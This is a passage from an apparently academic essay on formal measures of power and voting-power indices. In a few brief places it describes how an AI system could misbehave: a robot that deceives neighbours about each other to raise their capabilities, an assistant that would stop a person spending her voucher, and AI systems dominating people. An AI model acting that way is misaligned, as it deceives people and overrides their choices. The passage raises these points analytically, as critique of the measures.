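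Long menus do harm in Heitzig and Potham's model partly because each goal accepts only one option, so every mistake is a complete failure. When rewards are instead independent and uniform, a noisy chooser who misses her favourite option often picks something almost as good. If her choice probabilities are proportional to e^(3 × reward), her POWER_pol is 1/2 with one option and 0.60 with two, and it rises towards 0.72 as the menu grows.

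Adding worthless options lowers both measures. Suppose an agent in the two-door room takes a random door one time in ten and the best door otherwise. Its POWER_pol is 0.65. Adding a third door that leads to a pit with no reward under any goal lowers this to 0.63, because the agent sometimes falls in. Individual power, with the garden and the cellar as goals, falls from 0.85 to 0.80 bits.

### Ability and opportunity

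A critic could object that these measures describe the agent rather than the situation. Two people in the same room get different scores if one chooses more carefully, and a person who gets tired loses power even though nothing around her has changed. Someone comparing two buildings may not care how alert their occupants are, but a fire inspector needs to know both how many exits there are and whether people would find them in smoke.

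Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball and the other miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because she has everything she needs to serve. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus something else, such as an opportunity. On another, having a general ability means having the specific one in a certain range of circumstances.

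The best-policy measures describe how many opportunities a situation provides, assuming an agent who can use all of them. Individual power and POWER_pol also depend on the agent's ability to use them, so a low score may mean that she is far from the court or that she never learned to serve.

The philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability fits the lottery more closely. People have the simple ability to do whatever they in fact do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six. An intentional ability requires some control over the result. The lottery player has only the simple ability to pick the winning numbers, but a formula that takes a maximum over policies counts her as having the intentional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that control may come in degrees, which suits a measure that uses probabilities.

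Heitzig and Potham's capability is close to a graded form of the conditional analysis, a standard philosophical theory on which a person is able to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. Capability is the discounted probability that a goal would come about if she had that goal. Suppose a woman is so afraid of cellars that she would stay upstairs even if she had a reason to go down. A behaviour model that includes her fear gives her a capability of 0 for reaching the cellar, although the door is open and she can walk. It is unclear whether she lacks the power to go down or only the nerve, and the analyst settles this by deciding whether to include the fear in the model.

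To compare situations, an analyst can hold the policy-finding function fixed, as with Turner's imagined learning algorithm, and vary the surroundings. The result describes each situation for a standard person and is inaccurate for people who differ from that standard. A building whose only directions are written signs may give plenty of power to a typical reader but very little to someone who cannot read.

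### What learning does to power

Suppose the two doors have no signs, and the person does not know which is which until somebody tells her. The doors stay the same. The table gives the scores before and after she is told, with the garden and the cellar as goals, independent uniform rewards and no discounting.

| Measure | Before she learns | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment, true layout in the model | 1 bit | 1 bit |
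| Empowerment, averaged over both layouts | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| POWER_pol | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | −1 bit | 1 bit |

The information only let her use power she already had if power depends on the situation alone, but it gave her power if power depends on what she can find and do. The first view suits a lawyer who has to establish whether a door was locked, and the second suits anyone who worries that a company or government could disempower people by keeping them ignorant.

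Rob Miles asked Turner how power could ever change over time. If someone in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, she already seems to have the power she would have outside. Turner agreed that this was a serious issue for definitions based on the best policy. He said that an agent with consistent beliefs does not necessarily expect to gain power, because its expectations already include its plans. It sees its power change when something surprises it, such as someone opening a box it thought it could not escape.

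False beliefs can also raise power. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot following their objective might mislead people about one another's behaviour where correct beliefs would lower those people's capabilities. Suppose two neighbours could together lift a fallen tree off a road, but each stays indoors because they expect the other to. The robot falsely tells each that the other is already outside. Both go out, and each one's capability to clear the road rises from 0 to 1.

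### Information that takes too long to use

Some agents have all the information they need but cannot process it. Suppose a user types a 40-digit number into a machine, which shows a scrambled version of it. Different inputs give different displays. The scrambling is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, nobody can reverse it in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call such functions one-way.

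The machine's empowerment is log2(10^40), or about 133 bits, because an observer with unlimited time could work out from any display which number the user typed. But a user who wants a particular display can only guess. If each display is a goal and ζ = 2, her individual power is about −133 bits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes such limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Her uncertainty about Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average surprise she can achieve with those rules, where surprise is −log2 of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The usable information is then

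I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is her uncertainty without seeing X. If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. Intercepted messages in code carry a great deal of ordinary information about an opponent's plans, and almost no usable information for someone who cannot break the code.

Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on the direction. It is easy to get from the number to the display but practically impossible to get back. An agent that wants to bring about an outcome has to work backwards from the outcome to an action that produces it, so the relevant quantity for measuring power would be I_V(S′ → A). The maximum of this over action distributions would be a bounded agent's version of empowerment. For the machine, it would be close to 0 bits for a new user. If she had tried a million numbers and kept a list of the displays,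 it would be about 20 bits, since she could then produce any display on her list.

This version would lose a property of ordinary empowerment. Merging states in a description never raises ordinary empowerment, because of the data-processing inequality. But Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information. If someone replaces a thousand dials with one warning light, the operator may see more clearly what her actions do, even though the light carries less information. A coarser description can therefore give a bounded agent more power.

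Two more recent works study how the amount of usable information depends on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the content of data into structure that an observer can extract with a given amount of computing time and a remainder that looks random to that observer. With more time, the observer can extract structure from some of what looked random. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) adds that the order in which data arrive affects learners with limited computation. Two agents in the same room who have seen the same evidence could then differ in power because one saw it in a more helpful order.

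## Having power and using it

The scores in the previous section depend on how well an agent would choose under different possible goals, regardless of what it actually does. Political scientists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether power is this kind of capacity or consists of what people actually bring about.

The best-known definition, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), is that A has power over B insofar as A can make B do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of power by taking the probability that B does it when A acts and subtracting the probability that B does it when A does nothing. Suppose a driver turns left with probability 0.9 when a policeman signals to him and with probability 0.4 when the policeman does nothing. The policeman's power over the driver in this matter is 0.5.

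Dahl's definition contains the word "can", but the evidence for such probabilities comes mostly from occasions when A acted. In a later study of the city of New Haven, Dahl counted whose proposals succeeded. The philosopher Stanley Benn's definition refers to an occasion when A acted and "successfully achieved an intended result" by making a reluctant B do something. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, considers this definition the same as Dahl's except for the phrasing.

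The philosopher Peter Morriss argued in 1987 that accounts that define power through its exercise confuse having power with using it, a mistake that he and others call the exercise fallacy. Steven Lukes had defined power this way in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), but he later accepted that power is a capacity its holder may never need to use.

### A ruler who gives no orders

Suppose a ruler can impose a curfew on any night because people would obey her order, but in twenty years she has never given it. If power is a capacity, she has had this power the whole time, but if power is its exercise, she has had none, because she has changed nobody's conduct. *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Braham and Holler, 2005) gives a real example. The United States Congress can pass a bill over the president's veto with a two-thirds majority, and it has this power even if no president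 ever vetoes a bill.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* applies the distinction to AI systems. Systems that could control people illegitimately would dominate them in one sense, even if they never used that power. Bales treats active domination as a separate question, and thinks it is the one that needs more investigation.

Those who focus on the exercise of power have a reasonable worry about evidence. Suppose a second ruler's guards have secretly agreed to ignore any curfew. Her record is identical to the first ruler's, so nobody can tell the two apart from past orders. But the difficulty is in finding out who has power. Once we know what would follow an order, Dahl's own formula gives the first ruler a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The fallacy is to estimate the score from the record alone and take the absence of orders for an absence of power.

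Empowerment separates the two rulers in the same way. The first has 1 bit of empowerment each night and the second has 0 bits. A ruler whose guards would enforce the curfew half the time has 0.32 bits.

### Climbing the hill and coming down

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calls empowerment a potential quantity. It depends on the agent's body and on the information the agent can access, but not on the agent's policy. Capdepuy distinguishes it from the actual information flow, the amount of information the agent sends through its actions. For the ruler who never orders a curfew, the actual flow is 0 bits. If she ordered one at random on one night in ten, it would be 0.47 bits.

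If she ordered a curfew every night, the flow would fall back to 0, because an observer would learn nothing new about her decision from the empty streets. Yet she would be changing everyone's conduct every night, and her score on Dahl's formula would still be 1. The actual flow therefore measures how much her behaviour varies, which is not quite the same as how much she uses her power.

Ji and colleagues call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment. They define the effective kind for a set of skills. The agent picks a skill Z from the set, with every skill equally likely, and

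effective empowerment = I(Z; S₊),

where S₊ is its state at a random later time. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills can reach from the same starting state. Insisting on equal probabilities makes no difference to this maximum, since several labels can stand for the same behaviour.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that maximises potential empowerment takes the robot to the top, where it has the most routes to choose from. The policies that maximise effective empowerment from the top take it back down by a different route for each skill. They describe the first case as being in control and the second as actively exerting control.

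A small version shows why an agent cannot maximise both. Suppose four trails lead from a summit to four valleys, and the slopes are too steep to climb back up. At each step the agent can wait or take a trail. One-step empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits, at the summit and 0 bits in any valley. The table compares two ways the agent could behave at the summit.

| Behaviour | Information the next action carries | Average empowerment afterwards |
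|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Take each of the five actions equally often | 2.32 bits | 0.46 bits |

Potential empowerment is the highest effective value available at a given moment, so the two kinds of empowerment conflict only over time. Once the agent takes a trail, it can no longer choose between trails. If it could get back from a valley in one step, it would lose much less by going down.

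If rewards are independent and uniform, POWER is 5/6 at the summit and 1/2 in a valley, so an agent that maximised POWER would also stay at the summit. An agent that knows its goal would leave in four cases out of five.

Capdepuy expects the same of an agent that maximises empowerment. It should move to a highly empowered state and stay there, returning if chance pushes it away. He contrasts this with methods that reward an agent for avoiding static situations. In an experiment by Ji and colleagues, an agent in a grid could pick up a key that opened extra areas. Under the policy that maximised potential empowerment, the agent fetched the key and took it to the middle of the room, the best position for going anywhere.

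If we measured power by effective empowerment, we would commit the exercise fallacy, because the agent waiting at the summit would score 0. Effective empowerment is still useful for finding out whether anyone uses the options a situation provides. Many methods for teaching machines skills maximise it, but Ji and colleagues note that these methods do not by themselves lead an agent to a better starting point.

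### A plan without surprises

It might seem natural to measure an agent's power by how well it can achieve the goal it actually has. For a perfect planner, this measure never registers a change. Suppose chance plays no part, the agent knows exactly how the world works, and it follows its best plan. At each step t, let

total = the discounted rewards received so far + γ^t × the attainable utility of the current state.

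The total stays the same along the whole path, because the attainable utility at the start already included everything the agent was going to do.

The two-door room shows this with the goal that gave 0.8 to the room, 0.3 to the garden and 0.6 to the cellar, with γ = 0.9. The attainable utility in the room was 6.2. Once the agent is in the cellar, it has received 0.8 and the attainable utility is 6, so the total is still 0.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2. Attainable utility on its own drops from 6.2 to 6, but only because the agent has already collected its reward for the room. Only mistakes and surprises can change the total. For example, it would fall to 3.5 if the agent blundered into the garden.

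Yet the agent in the cellar has lost the ability to reach the garden. A measure can register this loss only if it includes goals the agent does not have. For a goal that rewards only the garden, the total falls from 9 to 0 when the agent enters the cellar. Attainable utility preservation, the method Turner described to Filan, relies on such goals. A penalty based only on a robot's own goal would never discourage it from shoving a box into a corner when that was the quickest route.

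Including other goals works less well for gains in power. Suppose a merchant saves for ten years and then founds a hospital, as she always knew she would. Most people would say that she became more powerful as her fortune grew. But a perfect planner in her place could have planned from the beginning to buy a yacht with the money, so the yacht was attainable all along. If getting it is worth 1 and γ = 0.9 a year, its attainable utility rises from 0.35 at the beginning to 1 when she has the money, only because the wait gets shorter. With γ = 1, it would not rise. When she pays for the hospital, the attainable utility for the yacht drops, as it should.

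In a world without chance, nobody can reach a situation that offers outcomes she could not have reached from the start. Turner's answer to Rob Miles, that power changes when something surprises the agent, applies to the merchant too. If her business had only a one in ten chance of succeeding, her attainable utility for both the hospital and the yacht would jump when it succeeded.

### May a measure of power use preferences?

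Including many goals is different from using a person's actual preferences. Political scientists have argued about whether power indices, which score each voter's ability to change the result of a vote, should use actual preferences. Suppose a federal government can pass a law if at least one of two provinces agrees. The government offers the first province almost nothing for its support, and the province accepts because the government would otherwise turn to the other one. The economists Napel and Widgrén concluded that the provinces have almost no power. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard index that ignores preferences, gives the government 2/3 and each province 1/6.

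Braham and Holler reject such use of preferences. They distinguish a game form, which lists the players, their possible actions and the resulting outcomes, from a game, which adds what the players want. They argue that power is an ability to affect outcomes, so it depends only on the game form, and a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's own preferences. They call this claim the "Core Theorem", though they admit it is not a theorem in the formal sense. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, answer each of the arguments for it.

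Braham and Holler argue that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. Suppose Robinson Crusoe has a computer on his island and would rather read *Treasure Island* than watch a Wagner opera. It would be absurd to conclude that he cannot watch the opera. Similarly, a province that would never refuse the government's offer is still able to refuse it.

Napel and Widgrén reply that Crusoe is a poor example because he is alone. Other people respond to what they think a person wants, and their responses change what she can bring about. For instance, what Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts.

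Ann and Ben's loan is a simple example. The greedy Ben had only one reachable outcome, because Ann foresaw that he would keep the money. If she knows that he would rather repay her, she lends, and he can then repay her or keep the money. The game form is the same in both cases, but the trustworthy Ben has 1 bit of empowerment and the greedy Ben has 0. Napel and Widgrén see a complication in that the trustworthy Ben could keep the money only by surprising Ann.

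This reply shows that other people's beliefs about a person's goal belong in the model, but not that the score has to depend on her actual goal. An analyst can take each possible goal in turn, work out how others would respond to someone known to have it, and combine the results. Napel and Widgrén themselves allow an analyst to treat preferences as random when assessing power in advance. POWER and empowerment, as usually defined, cannot represent such responses, because they use the same transition probabilities whatever the agent wants.

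Some people seem unable to want a particular thing. Braham and Holler consider a Crusoe with such a phobia of Wagner that he could never choose the opera. They say the analyst should remove that action from the game form, which leaves him with fewer possible actions than a Crusoe who merely finds Wagner boring. Napel and Widgrén object that strong aversion and phobia differ only in degree. Under Braham and Holler's rule, someone with claustrophobia loses the option of taking the lift, but someone who always takes the stairs for exercise keeps it, although neither will ever use the lift. Napel and Widgrén also cite David Hume, who thought himself no more in the power of an armed enemy restrained by fear of the law than of one in chains. They add that even a chained enemy might escape. They propose giving each choice a weight, which is zero if the choice is impossible and otherwise reflects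 plausible preferences and rational behaviour.

Drawing a line is difficult, but weights do not remove the need for judgement. The stair-climber would take the lift if she broke her leg, whereas the claustrophobic person might not. Weighting the stairs and the lift by how often each person uses them would hide this difference.

Finally, Braham and Holler appeal to the exercise fallacy. They argue that power is a disposition, like solubility, and a grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. Napel and Widgrén accept the comparison but point out that dispositions come in degrees. Some salts dissolve more readily than others, and plutonium causes cancer far more readily than the xenon hospitals use in lung scans. Measuring someone's power requires combining many possible circumstances, and Napel and Widgrén think that likely ones should count for more and those that rational behaviour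 rules out should count for nothing.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Napel and Widgrén agree that power is not a matter of how much a person likes the outcome. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), they propose measuring how much an outcome would change if the person behaved differently. They also accept that preferences matter little in a general election, where no voter's wishes affect how the others vote.

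Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, reject Braham and Holler's starting point. They deny that power has one true meaning, and ask why anyone should care about an ability if using it would be irrational. Their index compares the average distance between outcomes and what a player wants with the same average for a player who cannot affect the outcome.

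In one example, three legislators vote in turn on a pay rise, which passes with two votes. Each wants the rise but would prefer to vote against it. A legislator's payoff is 2 if the rise passes and they voted against it, 1 if it passes and they voted for it, 0 if it fails and they voted against it, and −1 if it fails and they voted for it. The first legislator votes against, and the other two then have to vote for the rise to get it. The first gets 2 and the others get 1 each. An index based only on the voting rule would not reflect the first legislator's advantage.

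But the first legislator's vote has no effect on whether the rise passes. If she voted for it, the second would vote against it and the third for it, so it would still pass. Once she has voted against it, either of the others could still defeat it. She gets the best result but has the least influence over the rise itself, so the example supports keeping success separate from power. Braham makes the same point with a slave whose wishes always match his master's, and who therefore always gets what he wants but may have no power.

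### Ruinous costs and powers that work once

If power depends only on which actions are possible, an action that would ruin the agent counts as much as a harmless one. Braham mentions a robber who demands "your money or your life" when discussing what it means to succeed, and the case is also a problem for measures of power. Before the threat, the victim could keep his wallet or give it away, and live either way. After it, he can hand over the wallet and live, or keep it and die. He has two possible outcomes both times, so his empowerment stays at 1 bit. POWER with independent uniform rewards also stays at 2/3.

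POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if every goal in the distribution gives 0 to being dead and the other rewards remain independent and uniform. We can make that change without knowing anything about this victim. A man who wants to die gets the same score as a man who wants to live if they face the same threat, so taking costs into account this way does not make the score depend on the preferences that Braham and Holler want to exclude. It does require a judgement about what most people have reason to want.

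The same approach works for partial penalties. Suppose the two-door room gains a third door, which leads to the attic, and going through it reduces the agent's reward by c, on the scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. POWER with independent uniform rewards rises by (1 − c)⁴ / 12. A door with no penalty adds 0.083, a door with a penalty of 0.5 adds 0.005, and a door with a penalty of 1 adds nothing. Empowerment rises by 0.585 bits whatever the penalty.

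Some powers also disappear when their holder uses them. Suppose one person has a voucher for any one of four meals, and another has a pass for one of the four meals every day. Each can also choose to eat nothing. The table gives their scores, calculated without discounting and with ζ = 2 for individual power.

| Measure | Voucher | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one day | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
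| Empowerment, whole trajectory over three days | 3.70 bits | 6.97 bits |
| Individual power over three days, each meal a goal | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Individual power over three days, each meal and each pair of meals a goal | 2 bits | 3.32 bits |

The one-day score cannot show that the voucher works only once. If every goal is a single meal, individual power doesn't capture this limit at any horizon, because the formula assesses one goal at a time and the voucher can buy any of the meals. To capture it, an analyst has to add goals that require using the voucher twice.

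Braham and Holler say that power in a voting body does not "wax and wane with its exercise". This is true of Congress, which can override one veto and then another. It is also true of the voucher in the sense that its holder has the same power this morning whether or not she will spend it at lunch. But spending the voucher reduces her one-day empowerment from 2.32 bits to 0, so an assistant that tried to keep her empowerment as high as possible each day would have a reason to stop her from ever spending it.

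## Voting power: when gaining votes lowers the score

The Shapley–Shubik index, which gave the federal government 2/3 and each province 1/6, is one of several formulas for the power that a voting rule gives each voter. A vote has only two outcomes and a limited number of ways to reach them, so theorists can check these formulas exactly. They have found many paradoxes, cases where a score moves in a direction that seems absurd. In one, a voter's score falls after it takes over another voter's vote.

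### Counting the occasions when a vote matters

In weighted voting, each voter has a number of votes, called its weight, and a bill passes if the total weight of its supporters reaches a quota. In the federal example, the quota is 3, the government has weight 2, and each province has weight 1. A voter is decisive when its vote settles the result, given how the others have voted. Theorists call each such case a swing.

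The absolute Banzhaf measure is the share of all the ways the others could vote in which the voter is decisive. With n voters,

absolute Banzhaf measure = number of swings / 2^(n − 1).

The provinces can vote in four ways, and the government is decisive in the three where at least one of them votes yes, so it scores 3/4. A province is decisive only when the government votes yes and the other province votes no, so it scores 1/4. The normalised Banzhaf index divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

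Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. Suppose the voters join the supporters of a bill one at a time. The voter who brings the total up to the quota is pivotal, and a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. The government is pivotal in the four of six orders where it doesn't come first, so its index is 2/3. Each province is pivotal in one order.

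Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the absolute measure to Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946. The American jurist John Banzhaf independently reinvented it in 1965 and was interested only in the ratio of one voter's power to another's. Penrose began with r, the share of all possible voting patterns in which the voter gets their way, and defined power as 2r − 1. Even a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time, so the formula removes luck, as subtracting 1/2 did for POWER. The government gets its way in 7/8 of the patterns, which again gives 3/4.

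The absolute measure agrees with two formulas from earlier sections. If the provinces toss coins, a bill passes three-quarters of the time when the government votes yes and never when it votes no, so Dahl's formula also gives 3/4. A decisive voter has 1 bit of empowerment over the result, and any other voter has 0. Context-dependent empowerment, which averages over circumstances, is therefore 0.75 bits for the government.

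Felsenthal and Machover also describe the measure as a price. Suppose someone gains £1 million if a bill passes, loses £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about the voters' intentions. She should pay up to £750,000 to control the government's vote.

### Giving a vote away and taking one over

A voter should not gain power by giving one of its votes to another voter. Suppose the quota is 8 and the weights are (5, 3, 1, 1, 1). If the first voter gives one vote to the second, the weights become (4, 4, 1, 1, 1).

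A voter should also not lose power by annexing another voter, which means permanently taking over its votes. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example with a quota of 11 and weights of (6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). When the first voter annexes a voter with one vote, the weights become (7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1).

The table gives the first voter's scores in both cases.

| Measure | Before giving a vote away | After | Before annexing a vote | After |
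|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.531 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.533 |

Only the normalised Banzhaf index moves the wrong way. Before the gift, each of the three small voters was decisive in 1 case out of 16. Afterwards they are never decisive, because the two large voters can pass a bill together and neither can pass one with only the small voters' support. The sum of all the absolute scores falls from 19/16 to 1, so the first voter's share of the total rises even though its influence falls.

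The same thing happens in reverse with annexation. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) gives a formula by which the absolute score of two merged voters is the sum of their separate scores. Here that is 33/64 + 1/64 = 34/64, so the annexer's influence grows by 3%. But each of the four remaining small voters becomes twice as likely to be decisive, since it now needs three other small voters on its side instead of four. The total of all voters' scores grows by more than 4%, so the annexer's share shrinks. Ben lost by gaining the option to keep Ann's money because she responded to it, whereas here nobody responds to anything and the annexer has lost no influence.

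The normalised index can also mislead a voter about whom to annex. With a quota of 9 and weights (3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1), the first voter's index is 0.400 if it annexes the other voter with three votes and 0.412 if it annexes the voter with two. The absolute measure is higher for the larger target, at 8/16 compared with 7/16.

Giving votes to another voter can never increase the donor's absolute score, because the donor was already decisive before the gift on every occasion when it is decisive afterwards. If the recipient votes yes, the supporters' total including the donor is the same before and after the gift, but their total without the donor was lower before. If the recipient votes no, the supporters' total without the donor is unchanged, but the donor added more to it before. The gift can therefore remove swings but cannot create any.

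### Influence or a share of a prize

These two paradoxes led Felsenthal and Machover to reject the normalised index as a measure of power in the mid-1990s. Holler and Napel (2004) quote their phrase "seriously flawed" in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*. Felsenthal and Machover later changed their diagnosis. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover says that he and Felsenthal had been among the many who confused two different ideas.

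The first idea is power as influence, the ability to affect whether a bill passes. It assumes that voters care about what the bill does, and the result applies to everybody however they voted. It requires no bargaining, so it makes sense even when the ballot is secret.

The second idea is power as a share of a prize. The winners split something of fixed value, such as a set of government posts. Voters bargain over their support and make binding agreements, which requires them to know how the others vote.

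Voting power has an absolute amount only when it means influence over the outcome, not a share of a prize. Machover compares two committees of seven, one that needs a unanimous vote and one that needs a majority of four. By symmetry, each member has 1/7 of the power in either committee, and the normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both equal 1/7. But if the other six members vote at random, a member's vote decides the result 1 time in 64 under unanimity and 20 times in 64 under majority rule. This absolute comparison makes no sense for shares of a prize, because the voting rule does not determine the size of the prize.

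This distinction explains the normalised index's odd results. The index gives each voter's share of all the influence under one rule, and a gift or an annexation creates a new rule with a different total. A smaller share under the new rule therefore doesn't show that a voter has lost absolute power. Felsenthal and Machover found a real example in the European Community's Council of Ministers. When Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost absolute power in the Council, but Ireland lost less than most, so its normalised index rose.

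The defence works only when power means influence. An annexer bargaining for a prize can offer everything it could before and more, so its expected share should not fall. Felsenthal and Machover therefore reject the normalised index as a measure of shares in a prize and regard the Shapley–Shubik index as the only serious candidate.

The Shapley–Shubik index has its own problem. Suppose the federal constitution changes so that a president must also sign every bill. The change affects the government and the provinces alike, so the ratio between their powers should stay the same, as the added-blocker postulate requires. The absolute Banzhaf scores halve, to 3/8 for the government and 1/8 for each province, and the ratio remains 3:1. The Shapley–Shubik scores become 5/12 and 1/12, so the ratio rises from 4:1 to 5:1. Machover calls this a flagrant violation of the postulate.

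Other requirements about vetoes count against the Banzhaf measure. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) tests both classical measures on five of them, including the added-blocker postulate and minimum levels of power for anyone with a veto. The Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. In the committee of seven, any member can stop any bill under unanimity, yet each member's absolute Banzhaf score is only 1/64, because a bill that needs seven random yes votes would almost always fail anyway. Machover notes that a voter who expects the others to oppose her would prefer the unanimity rule, although her score is higher under majority rule.

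The idea of a prize also lacks an agreed theory of how more than two voters would divide it by bargaining. The Shapley–Shubik index rests on axioms that Shapley proposed for games in general. One could instead calculate the shares from a model of bargaining, but Montero (2014), in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, finds that a popular model by Baron and Ferejohn violates several requirements that Felsenthal and Machover consider essential. In its equilibrium, for instance, a voter who is sometimes decisive can get nothing. If the prize idea is supposed to measure those shares, the requirements are in as much doubt as the formulas.

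### Losing votes and gaining power

In 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Bills decided by qualified majority needed 12 votes. The other countries all had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The four large countries had ten votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two, with a quota of 41. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. But in 5 of the 256 ways the other eight could vote, their yes votes add up to exactly 40, so Luxembourg's absolute Banzhaf score rose from 0 to about 0.02. Its other scores also rose from 0. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains in 1973, 1981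 and 1995 mostly to blunders in allocating the weights.

In the paradox of new members, an existing voter's power rises when a new voter joins. Felsenthal and Machover argue that this should occur. In an example of theirs, three voters have 30% of the votes each, a fourth has 10%, and the quota is 51%. Any two of the large voters can pass a bill, but no large voter can pass one with only the fourth, so the fourth has no power. A newcomer then joins with as many votes as all the others together, which halves their shares. The newcomer can pass a bill with any one other voter, including the fourth. The fourth voter's absolute score rises from 0 to 1/16, while those of the three large voters fall from 1/2 to 1/16. An index that kept the fourth voter at 0 would fail to reflect a real change in what that voter can do.

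Fischer and Schotter described a similar case in 1978, in which votes move between existing voters. With a quota of 70, the weights go from (55, 35, 10) to (50, 25, 25). The first voter loses five votes, but its absolute Banzhaf score rises from 1/2 to 3/4, its normalised Banzhaf index from 1/2 to 3/5, and its Shapley–Shubik index from 1/2 to 2/3. It used to need the second voter to pass a bill, and now it can pass one with either of the others. Fischer and Schotter proved that with six voters, whatever the initial weights, some redistribution produces this paradox on the Banzhaf index, and that the same holds for the Shapley–Shubik index with seven.

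Machover thinks this case surprises only a naive observer. The proof about gifts supports him because it shows how the two kinds of case differ. After a gift, the donor has only swings that it already had, so a measure that shows its influence rising must be wrong. Redistribution, however, can create swings. In this case, the first voter becomes decisive when only the third supports a bill. Holler and Napel point out that the paradox of new members is also a redistribution if we treat the newcomer as an existing member who had no votes.

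A third surprise is that an alliance can score less than the sum of its members' scores. In the Council of 1958, the absolute scores of France, Germany and Belgium were 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have scored only 0.75. Felsenthal and Machover don't consider this a paradox, because the scores are probabilities of events that can occur together, so their sum has no clear meaning. In *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005), they blame the habit of adding up influence on the older confusion of influence with prizes, which can be added up like money.

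### Refusing to vote together

Suppose the two provinces quarrel and refuse ever to support the same bill. Since each has lost a possible ally, neither should gain power. But the older way of calculating the effect, which leaves out the combinations that the quarrel prevents, makes both provinces look stronger:

- Two of the six orders are now impossible, because in them both provinces join before the government does. Each province is pivotal in one of the remaining four, so its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/6 to 1/4.
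- The government loses one of its three swings and each province keeps its one, so a province's normalised Banzhaf index rises from 1/5 to 1/4.
- A province's absolute score stays at 1/4. It rises to 1/2 if we also count the occasions on which the province's support defeats a bill by driving away the other province.

That last possibility reveals a fault in the model of the quarrel, because a bill backed by the government and one province would pass but would fail if the second province also backed it. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, object that a paradox in such a case may come from the strange rule and not from the measure. They also object to quarrels that affect only yes votes, since these can reduce a voter's power to pass bills while increasing its power to block them.

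In their version, two quarrelling voters who end up on the same side, whether for or against, achieve no more than one of them could alone. The government can overcome the opposition of one province, so after the quarrel it can overcome the opposition of both. It becomes a dictator, and the provinces' scores fall to 0 on every measure. *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* (2022) distinguishes twelve kinds of quarrel and finds that both classical measures behave properly for this symmetric kind. The quarrelling paradox is therefore more a problem with the older definitions of a quarrel than with the indices.

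### A heavier voter with a lower score

Local monotonicity requires that, under the same voting rule, a voter with more votes never scores lower than a voter with fewer. Both Banzhaf measures and the Shapley–Shubik index satisfy it. Two other indices violate it, and both consider only minimal winning coalitions, which are groups of supporters that would lose if any member left.

The Deegan–Packel index assumes that every minimal winning coalition is equally likely and that its members split a prize equally. Holler's public good index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain a voter and divides by the sum of these counts over all voters. The rationale is that the winners obtain a public good, which each of them can enjoy in full.

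With a quota of 51 and weights (35, 20, 15, 15, 15), there are five minimal winning coalitions: the first two voters, the first voter with any two of the last three (three coalitions), and everyone but the first voter. The voter with 20 votes belongs to two of them, and each voter with 15 votes belongs to three.

| Index | Voter with 20 votes | Voter with 15 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 0.133 | 0.200 |
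| Deegan–Packel | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.200 | 0.117 |

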